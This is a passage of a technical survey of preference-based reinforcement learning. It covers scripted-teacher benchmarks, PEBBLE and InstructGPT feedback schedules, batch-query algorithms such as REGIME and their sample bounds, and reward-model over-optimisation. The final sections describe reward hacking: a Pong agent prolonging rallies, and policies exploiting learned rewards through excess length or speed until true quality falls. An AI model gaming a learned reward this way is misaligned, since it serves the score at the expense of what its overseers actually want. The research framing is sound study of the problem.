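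| Skip | Refuses to compare two clips if both are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a clip of 50 steps, the Myopic teacher bases about 65 per cent of its judgement on the last ten. *RIME* (2024), a later method designed for unreliable answers, still uses teachers from this set. It explains that the Equal teacher declares a tie when the returns of two clips differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average return over a clip of that length. If the agent earns 800 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 40 per 50-step clip, so the margin is 4. The margin widens as the agent improves.

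PEBBLE and the PPO version of Christiano's method both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. The Mistake teacher gets only 140 of 1,400 answers wrong, but it's as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as a close one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there should be almost no errors when two clips differ by 5 in return. A wrong answer about such a pair adds as much to the fitting penalty as roughly 750 correct ones, so fitting shrinks the estimated gap. This may partly explain the poor results with Mistake, but it can't explain those with Stoc, whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

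On the Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle, even though the Oracle always picks the better clip. If two clips are almost equally good, a tie label gives the reward model that information, while a forced choice only indicates which one is better.

*B-Pref* also compared three ways to spread a fixed number of questions over PEBBLE's training. PEBBLE's own schedule asked the same number in each session. The second schedule started with twice as many and then asked fewer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and the third started with half as many and then asked more. In most tasks, neither alternative did much better than equal sessions. This test used only the Oracle, so it doesn't show which schedule suits a person who gets tired or needs time to learn the task.

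People tire, lose concentration, misunderstand instructions and disagree with one another, according to a review by Kaufmann and colleagues, who knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects this kind of training. People also label at uneven speeds, which can cause problems. In the 2017 experiments, the Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Answers given in a burst all concern what the agent was doing at the time, so the reward model may learn a lot about one stage of training and little about the next.

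Experiments with scripted teachers also don't show how hard each question would be for a person. Researchers usually compare methods by the number of answers they need, but a method that picks pairs with a predicted 50–50 outcome may be picking the ones people take longest to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend measuring labelling time as well. A scripted teacher can also judge forces that people can't see in a video, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint forces from the simulated robots' original rewards.

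### How the three schedules differ

InstructGPT largely collects feedback first and trains afterwards, apart from the comparisons of PPO models. PEBBLE instead asks its teacher for feedback repeatedly during training, and each session can include behaviour that the agent has learned since the last one.

On the Walker, PEBBLE asks seven questions per episode (140 every 20 episodes), whereas an algorithm like the one in *Dueling RL* gets one answer for every two runs. PEBBLE's total stays low because the agent learns the task in relatively few episodes and the questions stop when the budget runs out. The methods differ more clearly in timing, because PEBBLE's agent takes 20,000 steps without needing an answer, while the *Dueling RL* algorithm needs one before its next pair of runs.

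| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | PEBBLE, 2021 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answer | Throughout training, less often as it proceeds | In sessions, every 20,000 steps on the locomotion tasks | Mostly before the final reinforcement learning stage |
| Number of judgements | 700 comparisons for robots, 5,500 for Atari | 1,400 comparisons to match the true reward on locomotion, 50 to 200 for new behaviours | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each |
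| What the agent does meanwhile | Keeps training on the latest reward model | Explores before the first session, then trains between sessions | Waits for the reward model, then trains without new answers |
| Who judged | Contractors, the researchers and a program | A program for the benchmarks, the researchers for new behaviours | About 40 contractors |

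## Why is it impractical to ask a person in every round?

The algorithm in *Dueling RL* can't choose its next two runs until someone has judged the last two. Zhan and colleagues argue that this makes such algorithms slow and expensive to use with people. The judge has to wait while the agent acts and the program updates its models. Extra judges don't speed this up, because there is only one question at a time. Whenever the researchers change a setting and restart, they need the judge again.

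### The cost of waiting

Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots with 700 human answers, which took about four seconds each. Giving those answers in a single batch would take about 47 minutes. Suppose instead that the program needs five minutes after each answer to refit its models, choose two policies and run them. The five minutes is an invented figure, because Pacchiano and colleagues report no experiments. The judge would wait about 58 hours in total and spend little more than 1 per cent of the time answering.

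Ten judges could get through the batch in under five minutes, but they couldn't shorten the 58 hours. The delay would be much longer on a larger project. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. If each ranking had to wait for the one before it and a round took ten minutes, the work would take about 229 days with someone available day and night, or 688 eight-hour days.

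A developer could keep the judge busy by training many robots at once. If the judge waits five minutes for each robot's next question and takes four seconds to answer it, one judge could serve 76 robots in turn. This would save the judge's time, but each robot would still take more than 58 hours to train.

Four seconds is also a low estimate for *Dueling RL*, which compares whole trajectories, because it comes from clips lasting one or two seconds. Akrour's group also asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each whole-trajectory comparison took more than ten times as long. At 40 seconds each, 700 answers would take nearly eight hours even in one batch.

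The judge could do other work during each five-minute wait, but would then face 700 interruptions. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for robots that learn from a supervisor's corrections, treats such interruptions as a burden separate from the time spent helping the robot. If the judge needs 30 seconds to turn back to the robot each time, switching alone would take nearly six hours over 700 questions. PEBBLE asked its 1,400 questions about the Walker in ten sessions, so switching would take five minutes in total.

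Asking a person in every round makes tuning slow, because each learning rate leads to different policies and so to different questions. Trying five learning rates would take 3,500 answers and about 290 hours of waiting, whereas researchers who first collect a batch of 700 answers can reuse it for all five. Adding the old answers to a new run's data wouldn't remove the wait, because the run would still choose its own pairs and need someone to judge them.

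Christiano and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2017 to earlier systems in which the agent learned only during episodes when a trainer was giving feedback. In one of their Atari runs, the agent played for about 926 hours. Under that arrangement, a trainer would have had to watch for about 23 forty-hour weeks.

### The comparison with DAgger

Zhan and colleagues support their argument with an example from robotics. They write that DAgger, a method that trains a robot on an expert's corrections, can be impractical in some real applications, and they cite two papers for this observation.

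In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a robot first learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own while the expert indicates what it should do at each moment. The program adds these corrections to the demonstrations, retrains the robot on all the data collected so far and repeats the process. The corrections are useful because a robot that copies imperfectly gets into situations the expert never did. For example, a skilled pilot avoids trees early, so a drone trained only on that pilot's flights has no examples of the hard turn it needs when it is about to hit one.

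In the first of the two papers, *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest with a single cheap camera. They chose the method partly because it was practical. In an indoor test, the drone avoided every obstacle after three rounds of training. In a park, three rounds took a total of one kilometre of flight, or about 17 minutes at roughly one metre per second.

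The pilots did have trouble giving corrections, but not because there were too many rounds. While the drone flew itself, their joystick didn't control it, so they couldn't see the effect of a command and tended to turn too sharply. They also reacted late when the drone swerved. To help, Ross and colleagues drew a line on the screen showing roughly where each command would lead, and let the pilots label a recording afterwards, played at a third of its real speed.

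The other paper that Zhan and colleagues cite does treat frequent requests as a problem, and it proposes a way to reduce the burden on DAgger's supervisor. Some of the same researchers published stronger evidence against DAgger that year in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016). They asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. When the students steered the arm through 60 demonstrations, the trained robot succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. When they steered it through 20 and then corrected 40 of the robot's own attempts on video, it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

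Part of the trouble was that the students' corrections didn't match what they would have done themselves. Five of them later watched recordings of their own steering and tried to enter the same commands again. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Waiting between answers can't explain the result, because the students had corrected the robot's attempts in two batches of 20. They struggled to name the right command without seeing its effect, and a person comparing two finished runs never has to do that.

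In both experiments, people gave corrections over a few rounds of many runs each, which is closer to PEBBLE's sessions than to a question after every pair of runs. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about asking in every round. The argument about waiting doesn't depend on them, because it follows from how long people and computers take.

### Searching through pairs of policies

Even if an AI judge answered every question instantly, the algorithm in *Dueling RL* would be hard to run. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that several algorithms with strong statistical guarantees are computationally intractable even when the environment is a simple table of states. These algorithms have to find the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, which dynamic programming, the standard planning method, can't do.

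Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. It suits ordinary rewards because they add up, so a robot's best route from the fridge to the table doesn't depend on the rewards it collected before reaching the fridge. Uncertainty about a pair of policies depends on the square of a total, which doesn't split into steps in the same way. Suppose each of two steps can add 1 or −1, and the goal is to make the square of the total as large as possible. The second step should then add the same number as the first, for a square of 4, so the best choice depends on what came before.

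Asking all the questions in one batch doesn't remove this difficulty. Zhan and colleagues collect their answers this way, but their algorithm chooses what to show the judge by the same search for the most uncertain pair.

The difficulty is specific to these algorithms, since Wu and Sun's algorithm avoids the search. In each round, it fits the reward weights to the answers so far, adds random noise to them, and plans as if the noisy reward were the true one. It also adds noise to its estimates of future value. The noise is larger where there is little data, so the robot varies its behaviour widely at first and less as data accumulates. For the second policy, the algorithm reuses the one from the previous round. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of features, actions and steps.

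The method resembles Novoseller's posterior sampling, which also plans for randomly drawn rewards, but it comes with a regret bound for a finite number of rounds. That bound is very loose. One of its terms grows as

d^(17/2) H^(11/2),

where d is the number of features and H the horizon. With ten of each, this comes to 10¹⁴, even if every other factor in the term is set to 1. The robot can lose at most 20 in a round, 10 for each of its two runs, so the bound gives no information about the first five trillion rounds.

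### Rewards with known features

Both *Dueling RL* and the batch method of Zhan and colleagues assume that the return is a weighted sum of features specified in advance. The reward models in PEBBLE and InstructGPT are neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, so the proofs don't cover them no matter how the developers schedule the questions.

A researcher could bring a neural network within the theory by freezing every layer except the last. The reward is then a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs, or features, and the network has only the weights to learn. But the guarantee would hold only if some weighted sum of those features gave the true reward, which is hard to know beforehand. There might also be a thousand features, which would make the bound far larger.

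Wu and Sun have a second algorithm for more general reward models with a small eluder dimension. Their examples include linear functions, generalised linear models and a family of smooth functions used in kernel methods, but not deep networks.

The reward must be restricted in some way, because a learner cannot generalise from the answers it receives if rewards can follow any pattern. However, the problem itself does not require a list of known features, which is an assumption of the current proofs.

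### Nine million comparisons

The number of human answers in the bound of Zhan and colleagues grows as κ²d²/ε². If returns range from 0 to 5, κ, the factor for uninformative comparisons, is about 150. With ten features, a permitted error of 0.5 and all constants set to 1, the formula gives

150² × 10² / 0.5² ≈ 9 million comparisons.

At four seconds each, about nine million answers would take a person about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. That is about 6,500 times as many answers as the 1,400 that PEBBLE needed on the Walker task. InstructGPT's rankings contained at most 1.2 million pairs, many of which overlapped.

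The result depends mostly on the range of the returns. This table keeps ten features and sets the permitted error at a tenth of the range:

| Range of returns | κ | Comparisons | Time at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | about 260,000 | about 290 hours |
| 5 | about 150 | about 9 million | about 10,000 hours |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 49 billion | about 54 million hours |

Setting the constants to 1 makes the bound look smaller than it is. The full bound also has a factor of the horizon to the fourth power and, if the features have a maximum length of 1, another of at least four times the horizon. For runs of ten steps, these factors multiply the total by at least 400,000.

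The figure of nine million answers is an upper bound, which means that many are enough for every environment and every judge that meet the assumptions. In a particular kitchen, the same algorithm might succeed with a few hundred. Showing that nine million are necessary would require proving a lower bound, meaning that in at least one environment no algorithm could succeed with fewer. Wu and Sun acknowledge that their upper bounds may depend more heavily on the number of features and the horizon than necessary.

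The bound is large partly because of the problem and partly because of the algorithms and proofs. Any learner gets little information from a comparison with an obvious winner, but Chen and colleagues' method avoids the exponential factor for language models that give a single response. Batching alone doesn't avoid it, because the batch method's bound still contains κ².

### When a guarantee for every round is useful

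The number of answers used in experiments doesn't show how many are enough in general either. PEBBLE needed 1,400 answers on the Walker but 50,000 to teach a robot arm to sweep an object into a target, and no one could have predicted the second number from the first. Benchmark scores describe performance only on the tasks tested, while a worst-case guarantee covers every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks designed to mislead the learner with a small reward that is easy to find.

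To prove a guarantee, researchers also have to examine questions that a good score can hide. Wu and Sun complain that practical work often ignores whether the learned reward is accurate and whether PPO explores enough. Their analysis also led them to propose comparing a run of the latest policy with a run of an older one. As a policy becomes less random, two of its runs look more alike, so a judge learns little by comparing them.

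Regret is the right measure when every run affects someone, as in recommender systems and clinical trials, which Pacchiano and colleagues list among the uses of PbRL. Suppose one treatment is worth 0.5 more to a patient than another. A trial that gives each treatment to 100 patients before anyone looks at the results loses 50. If the better treatment was clear after 20 patients on each, stopping then would have limited the loss to 10. Unlike a PAC guarantee, a regret bound distinguishes between these two trials.

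The objection about waiting is also weaker in these cases. Someone using a recommender system is already present and can show a preference by choosing one of two suggestions. A patient's treatment takes weeks whether or not an algorithm uses the result. Asking in every round therefore adds little time to each round.

Laskey and colleagues warn that a bad policy can have low regret, but they mean DAgger's regret, which compares a policy with the best one for the places that policy actually visited. In their example, a racing car wrongly turns onto a muddy track and then drives along it exactly as its supervisor would, so its regret is low. The regret in *Dueling RL* compares each policy with the best one from the start of the run, so it counts all the time lost on the muddy track.

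This defence doesn't apply to a robot practising in a simulator or a language model answering stored prompts, where the judge's time is the scarce resource. In these cases, a bound on the number of human answers needed to reach a good final policy is more useful, and it doesn't require an answer in every round.

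## Can exploration be finished before anyone is asked?

A robot can explore a kitchen without anyone watching. If an algorithm also chose in advance which runs a person should compare, the person could answer all the questions in one session. Zhan and colleagues designed such an algorithm, called REGIME, and proved that it leads to a good final policy.

An algorithm can choose all its questions before it gets any answers, as statisticians routinely do in experimental design. For example, someone measuring how far a spring stretches per kilogram can decide in advance to hang a very light load and a very heavy one, because widely spaced loads give a more precise answer for any spring. REGIME applies the same idea to comparisons. It assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of spills, and picks runs whose features differ in ways that should reveal the weights.

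### How REGIME works

The algorithm has six steps:

1. The robot explores without any reward, and the program builds a model of where each action leads.
2. The program uses this model to calculate the average features of each policy, and picks N pairs of policies to compare.
3. The robot runs both policies in each pair once, and the program records the runs.
4. People choose the better run in each pair.
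5. The program finds the feature weights that make these choices most probable.
6. The program looks for the policy with the highest value under the fitted weights.

Only step 4 needs people, and they can answer all the questions in one batch. Zhan and colleagues note that any efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PEBBLE's, could carry out step 6.

Step 1 is called reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues first studied in 2020. To get the robot to leave its starting point, the program gives it an artificial bonus for each action, which shrinks as the robot repeats that action. The robot plans for the highest total bonus over a whole run, so it will cross familiar floor that earns almost no bonus to reach an unexplored corner behind the fridge. PEBBLE also explores before asking its first questions, but with no guarantee of how much of the environment it will cover.

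REGIME's proof requires the model to be accurate on average over the places each policy visits, so a large error about a spot the robot can hardly reach does little harm. The requirement is strict elsewhere. With ten steps, ten features, a permitted loss of 0.5, and limits of 1 on the size of the features and weights, the model's probabilities may be off by only about 0.00002. Reaching that accuracy could take an enormous number of runs, though no one has to judge them.

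The recordings don't depend on what anyone wants from the robot. If a second owner cares less about spills and more about delays, she can label the same pairs, and the program can fit her weights without sending the robot out again. This works as long as her preferences can also be described by a weighted sum of the same features.

### Choosing pairs without a reward

REGIME measures uncertainty about a pair of policies as *Dueling RL* does. If x is the difference between their average features, the squared uncertainty is xᵀV⁻¹x, where the matrix V is the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. REGIME picks the pair with the largest uncertainty, adds its xxᵀ to V, and repeats this N times.

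Suppose there are two features, the number of fast turns and the number of spills, and only three policies. Policy A averages two fast turns and no spills, so its features are (2, 0). Policy B drives slowly but spills once, so its features are (0, 1). Policy C leaves the robot parked, so its features are (0, 0). For simplicity, let V start as the identity matrix, so that the squared uncertainty is the squared distance between two policies' features.

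| Pair | Difference x | At the start | After choosing A–B | After also choosing A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | (2, −1) | 5 | 5/6 | 9/14 |
| A–C | (2, 0) | 4 | 4/3 | 4/7 |
| B–C | (0, 1) | 1 | 5/6 | 9/14 |

A–B starts with the largest value, so REGIME chooses it first. V then has the rows (5, −2) and (−2, 2), and the uncertainty about A–B drops from 5 to 5/6. The uncertainty about A–C falls by less, because comparing A with B mixes the effects of two fast turns and one spill. If B wins, the owner may hate fast turns or may not mind spills. C, the parked policy, has neither, so comparing A with C isolates the effect of fast turns, and REGIME chooses that pair next. The third choice is a tie between A–B and B–C.

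This calculation never uses the owner's preferences, so REGIME can't discard bad policies as the *Dueling RL* algorithm does, and it keeps running them until exploration ends. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real kitchen it could damage a wooden floor.

The proof requires V to start as a larger multiple of the identity, at least 4HR², where H is the horizon and R is the maximum length of the features at one step. With H = 10 and R = 1, the minimum is 40. REGIME would then choose A–B ten times before the uncertainty about A–C was as large as the uncertainty about A–B. The repeats wouldn't waste the judges' time, because wheels slip and cups wobble differently in each run, making all ten pairs of recordings different.

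### Why one batch is enough

Zhan and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that a designer wants to choose from. If the model from step 1 is accurate enough, and the number of labelled pairs N is at least of order

λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, REGIME's final policy is within ε of the best policy in the set. Here λ is the starting multiple for V, B limits the length of the weights, d is the number of features, and κ is the factor for uninformative comparisons. Leaving out everything except κ, d and ε gives κ²d²/ε². The number of states doesn't appear.

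The proof is easiest to follow if the model is exact. Write π* for the best policy, π̂ for the one that REGIME outputs, φ for a policy's average features, θ for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones. Under the fitted weights, π̂ is at least as good as π*, because step 6 picked it. It can therefore be worse in reality only as far as the fitted weights misjudge the difference between the two policies:

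value lost ≤ (φ(π*) − φ(π̂)) · (θ − θ̂).

For example, if the policies differ only by half a spill and the fitted penalty for a spill is off by 0.2, the loss is at most 0.1.

A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then splits the right-hand side into two factors:

value lost ≤ (uncertainty about π* against π̂) × (error in the weights, measured using V).

REGIME always chose the most uncertain pair, so every pair it chose was at least as uncertain as the pair π* and π̂. The squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs add up to at most d, up to a logarithmic factor, so after N choices the uncertainty of any pair is at most about √(d/N). Known results for maximum likelihood limit the error in the weights to about κ√d on the same scale. Multiplying these two bounds gives κd/√N, which falls to ε when N reaches κ²d²/ε².

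Unlike the proof for *Dueling RL*, this one counts only the loss of the final policy, so answers that arrive after all the exploration are as useful as immediate ones.

### How many answers this saves

In the *Dueling RL* bound, the number of human answers grows as (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε², where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. REGIME's bound on pairs of runs is of the same order, but REGIME needs human answers only for the κ²d² part.

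How much this helps depends on the range of the returns, which determines κ. The table assumes 1,000 states, ten actions and ten features, and shows each formula before the division by ε²:

| Range of returns | κ | *Dueling RL* | REGIME | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | about 100 million | about 2,600 | 39,000 times fewer |
| 5 | about 150 | about 102 million | about 2.3 million | 45 times fewer |
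| 7 | about 1,100 | about 220 million | about 120 million | 1.8 times fewer |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 49 billion | about 49 billion | 0.2 per cent fewer |

With a range of 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the older formula gives ten billion answers. At four seconds each, they would take one person over 1,200 years of continuous work. REGIME's formula gives the 290 hours calculated earlier. With a range of 10, though, nearly all the answers go towards learning the reward, and REGIME doesn't reduce the number needed for that. The same applies to the kitchen robot, whose returns have a range of 13.

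These figures compare two upper bounds, which may overstate the number of answers needed by different amounts. The *Dueling RL* algorithm drops bad policies early, which probably saves it many uninformative comparisons that its bound still includes. REGIME cannot do this, and its rule for choosing pairs can even favour comparisons with an obvious winner.

Suppose the owner's true weights are −3 for a fast turn and −1 for a spill. Typical runs of A, B and C then have returns of −6, −1 and 0. REGIME's first choice is A–B, where B wins 99.3 per cent of the time. In B–C, which it rated lowest, C, the parked robot, wins only 73 per cent of the time, so the answers reveal more about the size of the gap. By the usual statistical measure (Fisher information, summed over both weights), an answer about B–C provides about six times as much information as one about A–B. REGIME's rule cannot account for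 this difference because the information in a comparison depends partly on the true gap, which nobody knows before asking. A program that had seen even a few dozen answers could have switched to closer comparisons.

A Bradley–Terry judge gives precise information only about small gaps in reward. REGIME's bound contains the factor κ² because the algorithm ignores this when choosing comparisons. Experimental design for a spring doesn't have this problem, because a ruler measures small and large stretches equally precisely.

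### Environments with too many states to count

The model in step 1 can be a table of states, but REGIME's guarantee also holds for low-rank environments, where a limited number of hidden features determine what happens next. The program may have to learn those features itself.

Zhan and colleagues give a separate version for linear MDPs, where the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the same known features that determine the reward. This version needs only the average features of each policy, which it estimates using a series of artificial rewards, without modeling individual states. To estimate the average number of spills, for example, it assigns a reward of 1 to each spill and 0 to everything else, then uses the recorded exploration to estimate the policy's average total reward.

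For a suitable family of policies, the number of exploratory runs grows as d⁶, where d is the number of features, and doesn't depend on the number of states. With ten features, d⁶ is a million. But the full bound also includes the horizon to the tenth power, which is ten billion for runs of ten steps. The features must also predict where every action leads, so designing them is much harder than listing what the owner cares about. The number of human answers stays at κ²d²/ε², because people still compare whole runs.

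### Asking about single actions

In the version of REGIME with a smaller κ, people compare two actions in one state instead of two whole runs. For each of the H steps in a run, the program looks for two policies whose actions at that step would be most informative. The robot follows one of them up to that step, then the program draws an action from each policy for people to compare.

The algorithm uses the answers to estimate each action's advantage, which is the difference in value between that action and the best one. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimated advantage, so it needs no further planning. If every action's value is within 1 of the best action's, the formula gives about 2,600 answers per step before the division by ε². The total for ten steps is 26,000, compared with 49 billion for whole runs whose returns range over 10.

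This version requires the judge to foresee the rest of the run. It also needs more from the features, which have to describe the kitchen as well as the owner's wishes because the advantage depends on both. If someone rearranged the furniture, the old answers might no longer be correct.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) presents a method, slightly older than REGIME, that also explores without a reward and then asks for all its labels in one batch. People answer an easier question than a comparison. They see one state and one action, and label the action good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0).

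The program chooses each question by searching the recorded actions for the one on which two models of the teacher could differ most while still closely matching on all the questions already chosen. This calculation doesn't use the answers either, so the program can finish the list of questions before anyone sees it.

The number of labels grows as

H D² / Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. D measures the complexity of the model of the teacher's answers, and is roughly the number of features in simple cases. Δ is the margin by which the teacher beats a coin toss. If the teacher labels every action correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.3, and with ten steps and a D of 10 the formula gives about 11,000 labels. If the teacher is right only 55 per cent of the time, it gives 400,000.

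The permitted loss ε doesn't appear in this formula, whereas halving ε quadruples the number of answers REGIME needs. REGIME estimates weights that could be any number, so its estimates always contain some error. Kong and Yang's program only has to determine whether the teacher calls an action good more than half the time. It can then round its estimate to 1 or 0, which gives the exact reward. Getting a better policy may therefore require more exploration, but it doesn't require more labels.

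The result depends on the teacher having a clear opinion about every action. If people split evenly on whether brushing against the fridge is bad, Δ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A reward of 1 or 0 also can't express that reaching the table is worth three spills, though Kong and Yang describe an extension to several evenly spaced values. Their example is a backflip that earns 1 if it succeeds. A flip takes many actions, so the robot's state would have to record enough of the movement for a person to judge success from the last action.

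Kong and Yang tested the method in simulation on a small problem with a table of states. The method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that didn't select its questions needed about 200. With a margin of 0.05, it took about 150 labels and 2,000 steps in the environment to come within 0.01. For that margin, the formula gives 400 labels even if H and D are both 1, partly because it covers learning every reward correctly.

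If someone has recorded enough behaviour, Kong and Yang's program can skip exploration and choose its questions from those recordings. The bound on the number of labels stays the same, but the policy's quality then depends on how well the recordings cover the steps the best policy takes. For each of those steps, the permitted loss contains a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the step was recorded. A hundred examples of the right turn at the fridge make that term about ten times smaller than if there were none.

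### Random rewards instead of a search

Zhan and colleagues report no experiments with REGIME. Step 2 is as hard to compute as the search in *Dueling RL*. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that finding the most uncertain pair is a convex maximisation problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them.

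A designer could avoid the search by drawing up a shortlist of policies. A thousand policies make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, and REGIME's theorem holds for any set of policies. But the guarantee would then be relative only to the best policy on the shortlist, and the designer would have to choose a good shortlist before learning what the owner wants.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the search with random rewards. In each round, their program draws a set of feature weights from a bell curve centred on zero, which is widest in the directions that earlier pairs have covered least. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a good policy for those weights, and the robot runs both that policy and the one from the previous round. In the example with three policies, the program might draw 0.8 for a fast turn and −0.5 for a spill, which makes A the best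 policy. If the next draw is −1.1 and 0.4, the best policy is B, so the robot produces a pair of runs from A and B.

This version outputs a policy within ε of the best after a number of rounds that grows as κd³/ε². This bound has a lower power of κ than REGIME's but a higher power of d. With ten features, its numerator is about 22 million to REGIME's 49 billion when the range is 10, and about 5,100 to REGIME's 2,600 when the range is 1. The comparison is rough because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define κ using the largest gap that any allowed weights and features could produce, which may be much wider than the real range of returns.

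As written, the algorithm collects a label in every round. But this version uses the labels only to fit the weights from which it calculates the final policy, not to choose which policies to run during exploration. So a developer could let the robot finish all its runs before collecting any labels, and the result would be the same.

The work shifts to computation, because every round involves training a policy for a new reward. With a range of 1, ten features and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 510,000 rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that so much training may be too demanding. In theory, thorough reward-free exploration at the start could replace it, since the program could then plan for any reward using the same data. Zhan and colleagues write that such exploration methods are ready for use even in very complicated environments, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues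 treat it as an open question whether they can work in practice.

### Choosing among recorded pairs

A program can also apply experimental design after the robot has made its runs, by deciding which of the recorded pairs are worth showing to people. Another algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues records a batch of pairs and then picks questions one at a time, each time choosing the pair that most increases the determinant of V. The determinant is a single number that grows as the comparisons cover more directions. The program stops early if it reaches the value that it would have had after one question about every pair. (The algorithm then uses the answers to guide the next batch, so it doesn't finish exploring before it asks.)

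Suppose spills are the only feature and V starts at 1. In one of ten recorded pairs, the runs differ by three spills, and in each of the other nine they differ by one. Asking about every pair once would raise V to 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. Asking twice about the pair that differs by three spills also gives 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, so two questions raise V as much as ten.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent, as they would be under the Bradley–Terry model. A real owner who sees the same two recordings twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the program should put the question to two different people. Even then, their answers might agree because the same detail in the video misled them both.

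Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this method on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They compared it with a version that asked in every round and one that collected batches but asked about every pair. Each ran for 30 rounds of updates, and they repeated the experiment ten times. All three did about as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward. The method that selected its questions performed best and needed far fewer answers. However, a program supplied the preferences from the task's built-in reward. Balancing a pole is also one of the simplest control problems, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can run and that selecting questions can help.

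All these guarantees depend on a known list of features or a similarly restricted set of possible rewards. A program can plan comparisons that cover ten directions if it is given those directions in advance. A neural network that learns its own features from people's answers has no such list at the start, so the program can't check beforehand whether its recordings will cover what the network has to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues, who used neural networks, found that training could go wrong when all the feedback came at the beginning.

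## When does feedback have to continue during training?

Christiano and colleagues normally asked questions throughout training, but in one experiment they asked them all at the start. They trained the reward model on the answers, then used that model to train the agent without any more feedback. A program used the true reward to answer the questions, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game.

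The agents performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined with RL learning".

The agent probably learned to prolong rallies because the feedback covered only early clips, when it could barely play. It missed most balls and hardly ever got one past its opponent, so comparisons of those clips showed that missing is bad but revealed little about scoring. Suppose the reward model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. Winning a point then earns nothing and starts another rally, which the agent might lose, so the safest policy is to keep the current rally going. Anyone comparing a long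 rally with a won point would have picked the won point, but the feedback had ended by the time the agent could produce either.

The researchers' conclusion is broader than their experiment supports. The experiment shows that answers about an untrained agent can be a poor guide to skilled play, but not that a fixed set of answers about competent behaviour would also fail. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, mostly judged a model that already followed instructions fairly well.

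### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

In the Pong example, the reward model lacks information about something good. A reward model can also overrate something bad. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it is likely to find such mistakes. When this makes the true reward stall or fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, researchers call it over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways this can happen. The simplest involves random error. Suppose the reward model's score for a response is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. When a program picks a response for its high score, the expected true gain is

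predicted gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If both variances are 1, half of the predicted gain is real. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 above the average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above. Choosing with a perfect reward model would have gained 2.5. Random errors of this kind reduce the gain, but choosing from more responses still helps, so they can't explain why the true reward would fall.

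The policy's actual performance can fall when it moves to behaviour unlike any in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give high scores to extremely long ones, even though the extra length no longer improves them. The kitchen robot could have the same problem with speed. Suppose the early clips show it driving at up to half a metre per second, and the faster deliveries win. At two metres per second it spills the water, but the reward model has learned only that faster is better, so further training raises the robot's score while making its deliveries worse.

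### How far can one set of answers be trusted?

Measuring over-optimisation with people would require a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large one to measure the true reward.

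The true reward first rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the original model, the same quantity that InstructGPT's KL penalty limits. If d is the square root of this number, the true reward after training with PPO followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 (invented values). The true reward then peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 148, where the language model is no better than before training.

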